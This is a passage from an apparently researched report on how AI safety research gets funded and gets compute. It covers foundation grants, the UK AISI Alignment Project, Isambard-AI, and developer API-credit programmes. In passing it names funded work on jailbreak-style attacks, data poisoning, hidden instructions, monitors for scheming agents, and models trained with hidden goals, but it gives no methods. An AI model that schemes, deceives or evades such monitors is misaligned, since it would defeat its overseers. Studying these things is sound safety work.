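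Coefficient's decisions have become faster too. A grant now usually needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got approval for an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. An applicant to the 2025 call could wait longer than that for a reply to a 300-word submission. Coefficient chose Tsimerman's case as an example of its speed, so this comparison somewhat overstates the improvement.

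Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact. This may be a problem for a researcher who needs $20,000 of GPU time, because small grants also take up staff time and the foundation wants to prioritise its most important projects.

### Regranting through FAR.AI

A large foundation can reach smaller projects by letting another organisation choose them. Open Philanthropy gave $12 million for this purpose to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does its own AI safety research. On its web page *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI says the programme supports academics and independent researchers, but its capacity to evaluate applications is limited, so it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record. It also plans to open public calls.

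The page names four recipients. Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley is looking for ways to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than any human. Wenbo Guo at Santa Barbara is building automated attacks for testing language models. Ashwinee Panda at Maryland is trying to make safety training harder to undo by fine-tuning or other means. Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich has a project covering poisoned training data, model theft and instructions hidden in the text a model reads. FAR.AI gives no amounts for these grants, so it's unclear how much of the $12 million it has passed on or what share went to compute.

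Nomination saves the work of writing and reading weak applications, but it favours researchers whom established experts already know. A newcomer without a well-known supervisor has little chance of being nominated, and is also unlikely to have access to a university cluster.

FAR.AI also raises money for its own research. It announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences were among the main supporters.

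### Which calls remain open

Schmidt Sciences supported two other calls in 2026. One, a pilot on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models, appears in *Request for Proposals* (2026), a Tel Aviv University notice to its researchers. Schmidt Sciences co-funded the other, on the risks of many AI systems interacting, which the Cooperative AI Foundation describes in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The table gives the deadlines of the calls with published dates.

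| Call | Deadline | Size of award | Help with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | 15 April 2025 | usually $50,000–$5 million | cash for APIs, cloud and other costs |
| Schmidt Sciences, inference-time compute | 30 April 2025 | up to $500,000 | CAIS cluster, OpenAI credits |
| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | 17 May 2026 | up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | cash or the foundation's machines, API credits, engineers |
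| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability pilot | 26 May 2026 | $300,000–$1 million | – |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, multi-agent safety | 8 August 2026 | up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1 million | – |

All five deadlines have passed. Coefficient launched Project Tailwind around September 2026 for people who want to found ambitious AI safety organisations, so it doesn't replace the 2025 option of a quick grant for API credits.

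### How much of the money goes on compute

Both foundations see budgets before they make a grant, and Schmidt Sciences also receives a financial report every year, so they should be able to estimate how much their grantees spend on compute. Public records contain much less information. Schmidt Sciences' programme page gives project titles and its *Awardees* gives names, but neither includes amounts. Only some universities announce the size of an award. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, for example, describes Atlas Wang's project on removing sensitive information from a model's reasoning but doesn't give the amount.

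Aylin Caliskan received $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences for a project at the University of Washington, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). The project studies when and why language models engage in motivated reasoning, the human habit of bending an argument towards a conclusion one already favours. It appears to come from the 2025 call on inference-time compute, in which applicants first submitted 500 words and could request up to $500,000. The announcement was published on 2 April 2026, eleven months after the call's first deadline, and includes no budget or figure for compute.

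The missing figure matters because compute could take up a substantial part of the grant or almost none of it. If an experiment consisted of 10,000 conversations, and a reasoning model read 3,000 tokens and wrote 10,000 in each, it would cost about $5,300 on GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's September 2026 prices. Ten such experiments would cost about $53,000, more than a sixth of Caliskan's award. If OpenAI's free credits paid for them, the project might use a lot of compute but spend almost none of the grant on it. The same work could cost a few hundred dollars on a small open-weight model.

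The public record is similar for Coefficient's grant to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a training programme in machine-learning engineering for AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the foundation's description of the grant. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended £845,790 (about $1.04 million at the time), following earlier support in July 2024. The money came from its fieldbuilding programme, not its technical safety call. According to the description, ARENA gives people the skills, tools and environment they need for technical alignment work. The description doesn't break the grant down into teachers, rent and GPUs, or include anything about the application.

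Even a complete list of research-expense grants would not show how much money went to compute, because those grants can also pay for data from human participants. Some grants may not be public. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a forum post that adds up funders' spending, mentions nonpublic safety grants, apparently from Coefficient, but its author doesn't know their total.

The amount that grantees spend on compute is unknown, but it could be large compared with the spending of programmes that provide compute directly. If grantees spent 1% of Coefficient's 2025 commitments on compute, or $3.5 million, that would be more than CAIS spent on its whole cluster in 2023.

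## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, its largest grant programme, it announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving don't publish how much of their grant money is spent on compute. AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its own staff test advanced AI models for dangers. The Alignment Project funds outside research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, and on control, which means preventing harm from systems that don't.

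### From £15 million to £27 million

AISI launched the project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could get grants of up to £1 million and a share of the AWS credits, and companies working on alignment could get venture capital. The founding backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, the main public funder of British research), Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and Anthropic. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would provide compute too, but the government mentioned compute only from Amazon.

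In February 2026 AISI announced another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), nearly half of the new money. Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute also joined, along with several philanthropic and venture funds. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists only OpenAI's individual contribution, so it's unclear how much Microsoft gave.

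The project now has 16 backers, including AISI, and they share an application process. A university or nonprofit signs a grant agreement with one or more of the funders, while a company may get an investment in exchange for shares. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's contribution.

This arrangement lets a researcher reach many funders with one application. It also saves the funders from finding and assessing projects themselves. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives this as a reason for the company's contribution, since AISI already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals.

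The Alignment Project launched with £15 million ($20 million), which was large for the field. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Coefficient's own total for that year is much higher because it also covers security and fieldbuilding. One of the Alignment Project's backers, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, already had a bigger programme, the £59 million Safeguarded AI.

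Funding elsewhere has grown quickly since then. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026 alone. The journalist Tom Quinn called the project's funding a rounding error compared with the trillions going into AI development (Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*). That is true of nearly all safety funding, but a grant of several hundred thousand pounds is much more significant to a university lab.

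### From 800 applications to 60 projects

Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the organisation that would receive the money, which ruled out most PhD students, though they could join a project as collaborators. Independent researchers could also apply, and AISI said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would usually pair them with an organisation to manage the grant. Applicants to the CAIS cluster and Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call had to find an institution themselves.

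Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit an expression of interest. They had up to 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, 500 for what they would produce and when, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work.

AISI's research sponsors, the experts it assigns to projects, judged the submissions on five criteria:

- relevance to alignment and control
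- feasibility within the time and budget
- originality
- practical use of the results
- the team's ability to deliver, including whether it really needed the resources it asked for

A project had to pass all five. The last criterion is stricter on compute than those of Schmidt Sciences.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It planned to announce the shortlist one week after the deadline. If most applications arrived near the deadline, as they usually do, the sponsors had to assess about a hundred a day to meet that schedule.

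They shortlisted 101 applicants. Each then worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on the research plan and budget, and submitted a full application by 15 October. Expert reviewers who had not acted as sponsors assessed the applications, and a selection board made the final decisions.

The board funded 60 projects in eight countries. About one in eight applicants made the shortlist, but nearly 60% of those on it got a grant. Most applicants were therefore rejected on the basis of their short first submission, and AISI gave them no individual feedback.

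AISI had planned to tell applicants the outcome in November 2025. It announced the awards publicly on 20 February 2026, at the end of an international AI summit in India.

### How applicants asked for compute

The first application form had no separate section for compute. Applicants included it in their 200-word budget explanation, and shortlisted applicants worked out the details with their sponsor. AISI said that a larger request would not hurt an applicant's chances if they could justify it.

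A project could get compute as credits or pay for it from its grant. AISI said it had a "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers" for the credits. Applicants could ask for dedicated hardware, which no other customer uses, if their work required it for security or safety. This might matter to someone studying how a model could help with cyberattacks. When applicants asked how AISI would divide the AWS credits, it promised to explain later.

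AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also allowed grantees to spend cash on cloud computing. AISI covers all eligible costs, including small equipment minus its expected value at the end of the project, but not long-term capital spending. A server with eight H100s would almost certainly not qualify, although Schmidt Sciences' grantees can buy one.

AISI's simplest option for overhead favours projects that use a lot of compute. Under this option, an institution can claim 20% of the project's labour costs as overhead without further paperwork, but nothing on other spending, so £100,000 of GPU time takes £100,000 from the grant. An institution that wants more can calculate its actual overhead, but AISI then has to review the figure.

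AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its progress, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A group that rents eight H100s from Amazon for a month, at the price of $6.88 per GPU-hour that Narahari found in September 2026, has to pay about $40,000 before AISI reimburses it. A large university can easily wait for the money, but a small nonprofit may not be able to. Credits avoid this problem because the grantee never has to pay the bill.

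AISI recommended that projects it funds directly last four to six months, while those funded by other backers could run for six to 24 months. Several applicants objected that hiring a researcher could take up much of a short project. A team that already has people to run the experiments can use compute more easily in that time, because it can start renting GPUs almost immediately.

### What the credits were worth

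The average award is £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects). It's unclear whether the £27 million includes the Amazon credits. If it does, and the projects use all £5 million of credits, the average award is about £367,000 in money and £83,000 in credits.

At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution, £83,000 is about $112,000. This buys roughly 16,200 H100-hours at Amazon's list price, enough to run eight H100s for 12 weeks. The full £5 million buys about 970,000 H100-hours, while CAIS's 80 older A100s can provide 700,000 hours a year. H100-hours would have cost less than half as much at the average market price in late November 2026, but AWS credits can't be spent elsewhere.

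An even split is unlikely, because the projects need very different amounts of compute. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Much of that work is mathematical and may need hardly any GPUs. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, to make the outcome of training more predictable. AISI expects them to test it "at meaningful scale", which means training models repeatedly.

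LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, also has a project that might use a lot of compute. It is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. If only 20 of the 60 projects need large amounts of compute, those 20 could each have £250,000 of credits.

AISI has not published how it divided the £5 million in credits that Amazon promised in 2025, or how much of them researchers have used. OpenAI described compute as optional for grantees, so some may have received none. The £5 million is therefore a maximum, and researchers could have received much less. AISI also has not given an amount for its API credits.

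The first papers also give little information about compute credits. Grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving funded *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), a paper on midtraining, the stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and the later training that turns it into an assistant. The researchers thanked both funders for grants but did not mention compute credits. They may have paid for their GPUs in cash, or counted any credits as part of a grant.

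### The second round

When AISI announced the awards in February, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August, however, applications were closed and AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It gave no reason, but said it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

The 2026 round therefore offered researchers nothing. More than 740 applications had failed in 2025, and AISI had told those applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again in a future round. Anyone who spent the spring revising a proposal had to find another funder.

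### Company money and independence

Four of the backers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, develop AI models or sell access to them. At the launch, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued that the project's heavy reliance on companies raised questions about its independence, and noted that AISI also depends on companies for voluntary access to their models. AISI has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both support its grant programme.

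City AM gave no example of a company influencing a grant. OpenAI says its money does not change the selection process or create a new one, and only lets AISI fund more projects it has already vetted. The dates support this, at least for the early stages, because AISI had published its criteria, chosen its shortlist and received the full applications months before it announced OpenAI's contribution.

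AISI has not answered the criticism directly, but its rules show how much control it has. Its own research sponsors eliminated most applicants when they chose the shortlist, and a panel independent of those sponsors assessed the rest. But the rules allow each funder to score the full applications by its own criteria, and AISI considers those scores in the final decisions. It did not explain how much the scores count, or whether a funder can block a project that another funder is willing to pay for.

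AI companies also have ties to some of the programme's advisers, who guide its research focus. The advisers include Zico Kolter, the OpenAI board member with a Schmidt Sciences grant, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, which doesn't back the programme. Most of the other advisers are university researchers, and AISI doesn't list choosing grants among their tasks.

Restrictions on publication could be a more serious problem. AISI said it would decide on any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder, and advised applicants to check the funder's requirements before releasing results. Researchers whose findings might embarrass a funder that develops AI models would want to agree on these terms in advance. There is no public evidence that any funder has delayed or prevented a paper.

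Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, made a different objection in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). He welcomed the funding but warned that depending too much on foreign technology companies could give them influence over British data and infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument, since Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft for cloud customers. The argument still applies to the AWS credits, because researchers who use them rely on one American company's machines.

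### Smaller grants and other countries' institutes

AISI ran two smaller schemes before the Alignment Project. It organised its first, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, with two parts of UKRI, according to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024). The grants support research on the risks of using AI throughout society, such as in hospitals, power grids and financial markets. Cummings (2026), in *UK AISI awards 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants*, put the grants' total value at about £4 million.

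The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 for research on security problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI, according to AISI's *Grants*. Researchers at universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply. AISI wanted projects that would not happen without its money, and offered some of them compute. It originally paid grantees only when they finished, so a team that needed to rent GPUs would have had to cover the whole bill until then. AISI switched to monthly payments after applicants told it about their cash-flow problems.

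| AISI scheme | Size of award | Projects | Total | Help with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | up to £200,000 | 20 | about £4 million | – |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 | – | – | case by case |
| Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million | 60 | £27 million | up to £5 million in AWS credits, API credits |

Canada's AI Safety Institute took part in the Alignment Project with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. CIFAR advertised the call to researchers in August 2025 (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). Canadian applicants used the same process as everyone else. The British announcements don't include the size of Canada's or Australia's contribution.

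### Isambard-AI

Safety researchers can also use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol. It has about 5,300 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU similar to an H100. Running all year, they provide about 46 million GPU-hours, 66 times as many as the CAIS cluster. The government paid for the machine partly to support research on reducing the risks of advanced AI, "particularly AI safety", according to the grant terms published by Isambard.

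Researchers in the UK can apply for compute time through UKRI. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three routes, all of which provide compute but no money. The table also shows what the same number of H100-hours would cost at Lambda's October 2026 rate of $4.29 per H100-hour.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Time to use them | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | up to 10,000 | 3 months | up to $43,000 |
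| Rapid Access | small and medium-sized UK organisations | up to 20,000 | 3 months | up to $86,000 |
| AI Open Access | UK researchers and AI developers | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | $215,000–$6 million |

The Gateway route suits many safety projects. It is for newcomers to AI supercomputers and people testing their methods before a larger application, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Its 10,000 GPU hours would cover about 40 six-week projects that each use one GPU during working hours, or let a single team run four or five GPUs day and night for the full three months.

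The largest allocations are harder for safety researchers to get. The priority areas in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* include nuclear fusion, medical research and new materials, but not AI safety. A safety project might qualify as "AI-driven research and scientific discovery", although this category seems to be for people who use AI to do science rather than those who study AI.

Researchers can also get computing time through AISI. A diagram in STFC's *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), a set of slides on the security of public computing facilities, shows AISI with its own share of the Isambard system's capacity. The size of that share isn't public, but one outside group has received substantial computing time through AISI.

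The group is Geodesic Research, a nonprofit in Cambridge that started in July 2025. It studies how the text used early in training affects a model's later behaviour, which requires training models on large amounts of data. In one of its projects with AISI, it is investigating whether science fiction can make AI misaligned with human interests, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

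In a funding application on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, Geodesic reported receiving about $500,000 worth of H100 time from AISI in 12 months. It also listed $210,000 from Open Philanthropy and $124,660 from AISI that two of its researchers had received before they founded the organisation. Compute was therefore about 60% of the support it listed. At $2.95 an hour, the market estimate for late November 2026, $500,000 buys about 170,000 GPU-hours, or 17 times the Gateway limit.

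In a recruitment post, Geodesic Research said it now had the compute to experiment at every stage of training. It told potential donors that no other organisation outside the leading AI companies could do open safety research on the first stage of training at scale. Geodesic acknowledged that its early results might not hold for larger models, a risk that remains even with this much compute.

In September 2026 Geodesic published *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* and wrote that the work was possible only because AISI had granted it access to Isambard-AI. The researchers also thanked the Bristol staff for help with technical problems. They still needed commercial models to write training text and grade answers, and used API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for this.

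## API credits from AI developers

Geodesic used API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Isambard-AI. Both companies have standing programmes that give outside researchers free use of their models. The programmes are easy to apply to, but the known awards for safety research are small. Researchers are also in an awkward position when the company giving them credits makes the models they want to test.

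### OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits to spend on any of its publicly available models within 12 months. It reopened the programme with changes in February 2025 and was still advertising it in August 2026. R&D World listed it in 2026 as one of OpenAI's current offers to academics.

According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must currently be affiliated with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, and must live in a country where OpenAI sells its API. OpenAI particularly wants to help early-stage researchers and people with little money or institutional support, but the affiliation rule seems to exclude anyone who works entirely alone. Reviewers check that the proposal is relevant and fits the programme's priorities, and that the applicant and institution are genuine.

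The reviews take place in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants receive their credits four to six weeks later. Someone who applies in early April may not be able to start until late July or August. Many university groups could pay for the same amount of API use from their own budgets instead of waiting.

Unused credits expire after a year, and OpenAI doesn't extend them. A researcher who needs more has to apply again and describe their progress. Credits also stay with the institution named in the application, so a postdoc who changes university loses them and has to reapply. New users may run into rate limits, which cap how many queries they can send in a given time. To raise the cap, they have to register a payment card, even though the credits cover the bill.

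In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had two different lists of eligible topics online. Both included alignment, fairness, the misuse of models and AI's effects on society. The programme page also listed robustness and interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* left those two out and added economic effects, how people interact with AI, how models apply what they have learned to new tasks, and models that handle images or sound. OpenAI says on the programme page that it welcomes projects outside the list given there.

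### Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program

Anthropic began giving selected safety researchers access to Claude in 2022, before the model was on sale, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. In 2024, alignment researchers could apply by emailing Anthropic their institution and role, two or three sentences about their plan, and links to their most relevant work. Anthropic promised to reply within a few business days.

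Anthropic gives free API credits to people working on AI safety through what is now called the External Researcher Access Program. The credits pay for the company's standard models. Anthropic doesn't give participants access to unreleased or experimental models because the programme has too many users. It asks research groups with many members to apply for a single shared account, and invites them to send an updated application if their needs change.

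The programme appears to be open. Anthropic included it in a summary of its voluntary commitments in July 2026 but gave no amount or number of recipients. In September, Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* still directed alignment researchers to it.

In 2025 Google's Gemini Academic Program offered university researchers API credits and higher rate limits. Safety researchers at universities could apply, but Google didn't design the programme specifically for them.

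### Larger awards for other sciences

Anthropic publishes much more about its credits for scientists in other fields. Through its AI for Science programme, it offered up to $20,000 in credits over six months, mainly for biology and the life sciences, and reviewed applications monthly. In July 2026 it opened a two-week call for research on rare genetic diseases, with up to $50,000 in credits per award (Anthropic, 2026). Later that year it extended AI for Science to more fields, with up to $50,000 per project.

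| Programme | Main subject | Maximum credits | Time to use them | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | safety and social effects of AI | $1,000 | 12 months | quarterly |
| Anthropic, External Researcher Access Program | AI safety and alignment | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, AI for Science | biology and life sciences | $20,000 | 6 months | monthly |
| Anthropic, rare disease call | rare genetic diseases | $50,000 | 6 months | deadline 2 August 2026 |
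| Anthropic, AI for Science (expanded) | most sciences | $50,000 | – | – |

A rare-disease project can therefore get 50 times as much from Anthropic as a safety project can get from OpenAI. Anthropic may well give safety researchers more than $1,000, and biologists may need more tokens, since some of them have Claude read large collections of papers and patient data. But a company also has a commercial reason to be more generous to scientists, because one who finds a new use for Claude brings good publicity and may become a customer, while a safety researcher is usually looking for faults.

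A safety researcher could apply to AI for Science, because computer science is an eligible field and the program has been open to any researcher since its expansion. However, the selection criteria include how valuable Claude would be to the project, which favors researchers who use the model as a tool over those who try to make it misbehave.

From 23 November 2026, university researchers could also apply to OpenAI for three free ChatGPT Plus seats for up to a year, according to the company's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The seats are useful for writing and coding but impractical for running thousands of scripted tests.

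### How many tests an award pays for

OpenAI's $1,000 covers many short conversations with a small model. The table uses the same test sizes as before: a short conversation with 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the same conversation with 10,000 output tokens because the model reasons at length, and a 50-step agent task without caching. Prices are OpenAI's from September 2026 and Anthropic's from the start of December.

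| Test | $1,000 on GPT-5.6 Luna | $1,000 on GPT-6 Astra | $50,000 on Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | about 556,000 | 12,500 | about 1.56 million |
| Conversations with long reasoning | about 79,000 | about 1,890 | about 236,000 |
| 50-step agent tasks | about 1,850 | 37 | about 4,670 |

The award pays for 12,500 conversations on Astra, so a researcher can run the experiment described earlier, with 1,000 scenarios repeated ten times, and have $200 left for grading. Grading the transcripts costs about $10 with Luna and about $500 with Astra. With Astra as the grader, the experiment would exceed the award at the standard rate, but sending everything as a batch at half price would reduce the total to about $650.

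The award is much less useful for testing agents. If none of the 37 runs on Astra showed misbehaviour, the researcher could say with 95% confidence only that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 8% of runs. That limit is too high for a company deciding whether to release an agent that might delete users' files. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 runs without misbehaviour, costing roughly $8,000. Caching would reduce the cost, but probably not enough for the award to cover comparing several agents or repeating the test under different conditions.

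A $1,000 credit may cover a whole paper for a student with a well-defined question about how models answer, but for most other projects it pays only for a pilot study.

### What the credits leave out

API credits pay for a model's answers but usually do not give access to the internal activations that produced them. Pacchiardi's lie detector could run entirely on credits, because it needs only the model's answers to unrelated questions asked after a suspected lie. Credits would not have been enough for the work on representation engineering, which relied on activations. OpenAI's programme page invites proposals on how models work "mechanistically", but a researcher with ordinary API access would have to infer this from the model's behaviour or do most of the work on an open-weight model.

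Researchers can't use credits for ordinary queries to retrain a model. Anthropic excludes fine-tuning from its AI for Science program, and OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users. A researcher who wants to train a hidden goal into a model needs GPUs or the separate fine-tuning credits that Thinking Machines offers.

The companies also leave their safeguards on. This is a problem for red-teamers, who try to make a model do something harmful so that its developer can fix the weakness, because their experiments can look just like misuse. OpenAI requires grantees to follow its usual policies and tells anyone whose account it has suspended by mistake to file an appeal. Under its AI for Science rules, Anthropic will act against any account whose prompts break its usage policy too often, even if the account belongs to a red-teaming project. The harm from a suspension halfway through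 an experiment could far outweigh the value of the credits.

Some researchers can get safeguards relaxed through separate programmes, which Anthropic's *Usage Policy* limits to certain high-risk fields. Anthropic has three levels of access for cybersecurity. Independent researchers can apply for the first, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking whether suspected vulnerabilities are real. Authorised attacks on computer systems require the second. In biology, OpenAI gives more detailed answers on sensitive topics to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. Anthropic said that some of its rare-disease grantees might get exemptions from its biology filters. None of these arrangements obviously covers a researcher who wants to test whether a model will deceive its user or help with fraud.

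Researchers can't count on a model remaining available. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was shutting off Codex, a code-writing model that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. After complaints, it kept Codex available to researchers through its Researcher Access Program. Nobody can properly repeat an experiment without the same version of the model, because a different result may come from the new model rather than a mistake in the original study. Credits that last a year don't solve this, since they only cover the models the company sells during that year. Open-weight models avoid the problem because researchers can keep their own copies.

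### The AI Safety Fund

Developers have also given money. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners. The partners were Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The companies and their partners contributed more than $10 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

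The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, managed the fund independently. For the first round, in April 2024, it invited particular researchers to apply for grants to develop better ways of evaluating the most advanced models, instead of holding an open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund paid only for research on models that companies had already released, so grantees couldn't use the grants to look for problems before a model's release.

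The second round was open to applicants and covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The most recent call closed in January 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. In June Meridian announced that it was shutting down, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published on 11 December 2025, lists 11 grantees chosen from more than 100 proposals. They had received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000.

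Several of the projects probably make many API queries. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, is building monitors that look for scheming in AI agents without access to their internals. The University of Illinois is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. Other projects spend more on people, such as Morgan State University's comparison of how well humans do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The Forum gave no amounts for individual projects or for compute.

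The change of manager weakened one of the fund's safeguards, because an independent organisation no longer separates the developers from the researchers and the developers' own association runs the fund. The Forum described the 2025 review as rigorous but didn't say who carried it out, so it's unclear whether Meridian or the Forum made the final selection. The awards had used about half of the original $10 million, and the Forum plans to spend the rest on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in AI safety and security.

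In December 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme that Eric Schmidt helped fund. University labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a $150,000 fellowship, half of it for compute and other research costs. Applications closed in February 2024, and in May OpenAI dissolved the team behind the programme.

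### The company under study chooses who studies it

A developer that gives researchers API credits directly decides who gets help to examine its models and whether they get more. To get a second award from OpenAI, researchers must send it a report on the first, even if they have just published damaging findings about GPT-6.

API credits from a developer can affect research even if the company never rejects a critic's application. Applicants propose projects that fit the company's list of topics. They may also soften a conclusion because they expect to apply again. Free credits make one company's models cheaper to study than another's, so researchers may test the models they have credits for and leave out a competitor's models that deserve more attention.

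It is hard to find out how often any of this happens. OpenAI's programme page and FAQ don't list recipients or an acceptance rate, so outsiders can't use them to compare how critics and other applicants fare. Researchers who avoided a subject have little reason to say so.

The main counterargument is that anyone can buy API access. Anthropic reminds AI for Science applicants that they can pay for credits while they wait for a decision. A critic rejected by OpenAI can still run the same experiment on the same model, but has to find $1,000 elsewhere. The awards are also too small to make most established researchers change their conclusions. These arguments are fairly convincing for a professor with other grants, but less so for the early-stage researchers with limited resources whom OpenAI says it most wants to help.

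Developers have more influence over research that depends on access they don't sell. A researcher can't buy access to an unreleased model, and Anthropic reserves such access for a very small number of testing partners. A developer can also close the account of a paying customer who breaks its terms. Shayne Longpre and colleagues compared the policies for seven AI systems, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini, and called them "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". According to Stanford HAI's summary of the study, well-meaning researchers had to wait for replies from unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts.

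### Ways to protect independence

One solution is to let another organisation choose the researchers. Schmidt Sciences selected the projects that would receive OpenAI's credits, and AISI does the same with OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. The developer still supplies the credits or money, but it doesn't judge each proposal's research question. This protection depends on the intermediary continuing to operate, as the AI Safety Fund found when Meridian closed.

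Cash from a foundation makes researchers even more independent of AI developers, because they buy API access as ordinary customers and the developer has no grant to withhold if it dislikes what they publish. Coefficient Giving invited requests for API credits alone in its 2025 call. In July 2026 it gave Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, $600,000 for its compute budget, which is 600 times OpenAI's largest credit award.

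Published criteria also help if they are specific. OpenAI publishes its criteria, but reviewers could use one such as fit with the programme's priorities to justify almost any rejection. AISI's reviewers also have to judge whether a project is feasible, original and practically useful, but unlike OpenAI's, they are not deciding whether outsiders should examine their own employer's product.

Legal protection addresses a different fear, that the company will close a researcher's account or sue. Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people for research done in good faith. HackerOne, which runs schemes that reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, has written a version that companies can adopt, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research and to waive, to a limited extent, any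 terms of service that would interfere with that research. The promise covers only research that people report to the company while its programme is running, and it doesn't oblige the company to give anyone credits.

A contract can protect researchers' right to publish. In spring 2026 Anthropic chose three groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR, to study how people use Claude, with about 250,000 conversations for each study. The researchers chose their own questions but saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse the model. It had no other say over the findings, so the researchers could publish results that were inconvenient for the company. In each study, Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories because they described how users had got around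 its safeguards, and it told the researchers which ones. A company could in principle abuse its right to check accuracy, but these terms are much clearer than those of an ordinary credit award.

### METR takes tokens but not money

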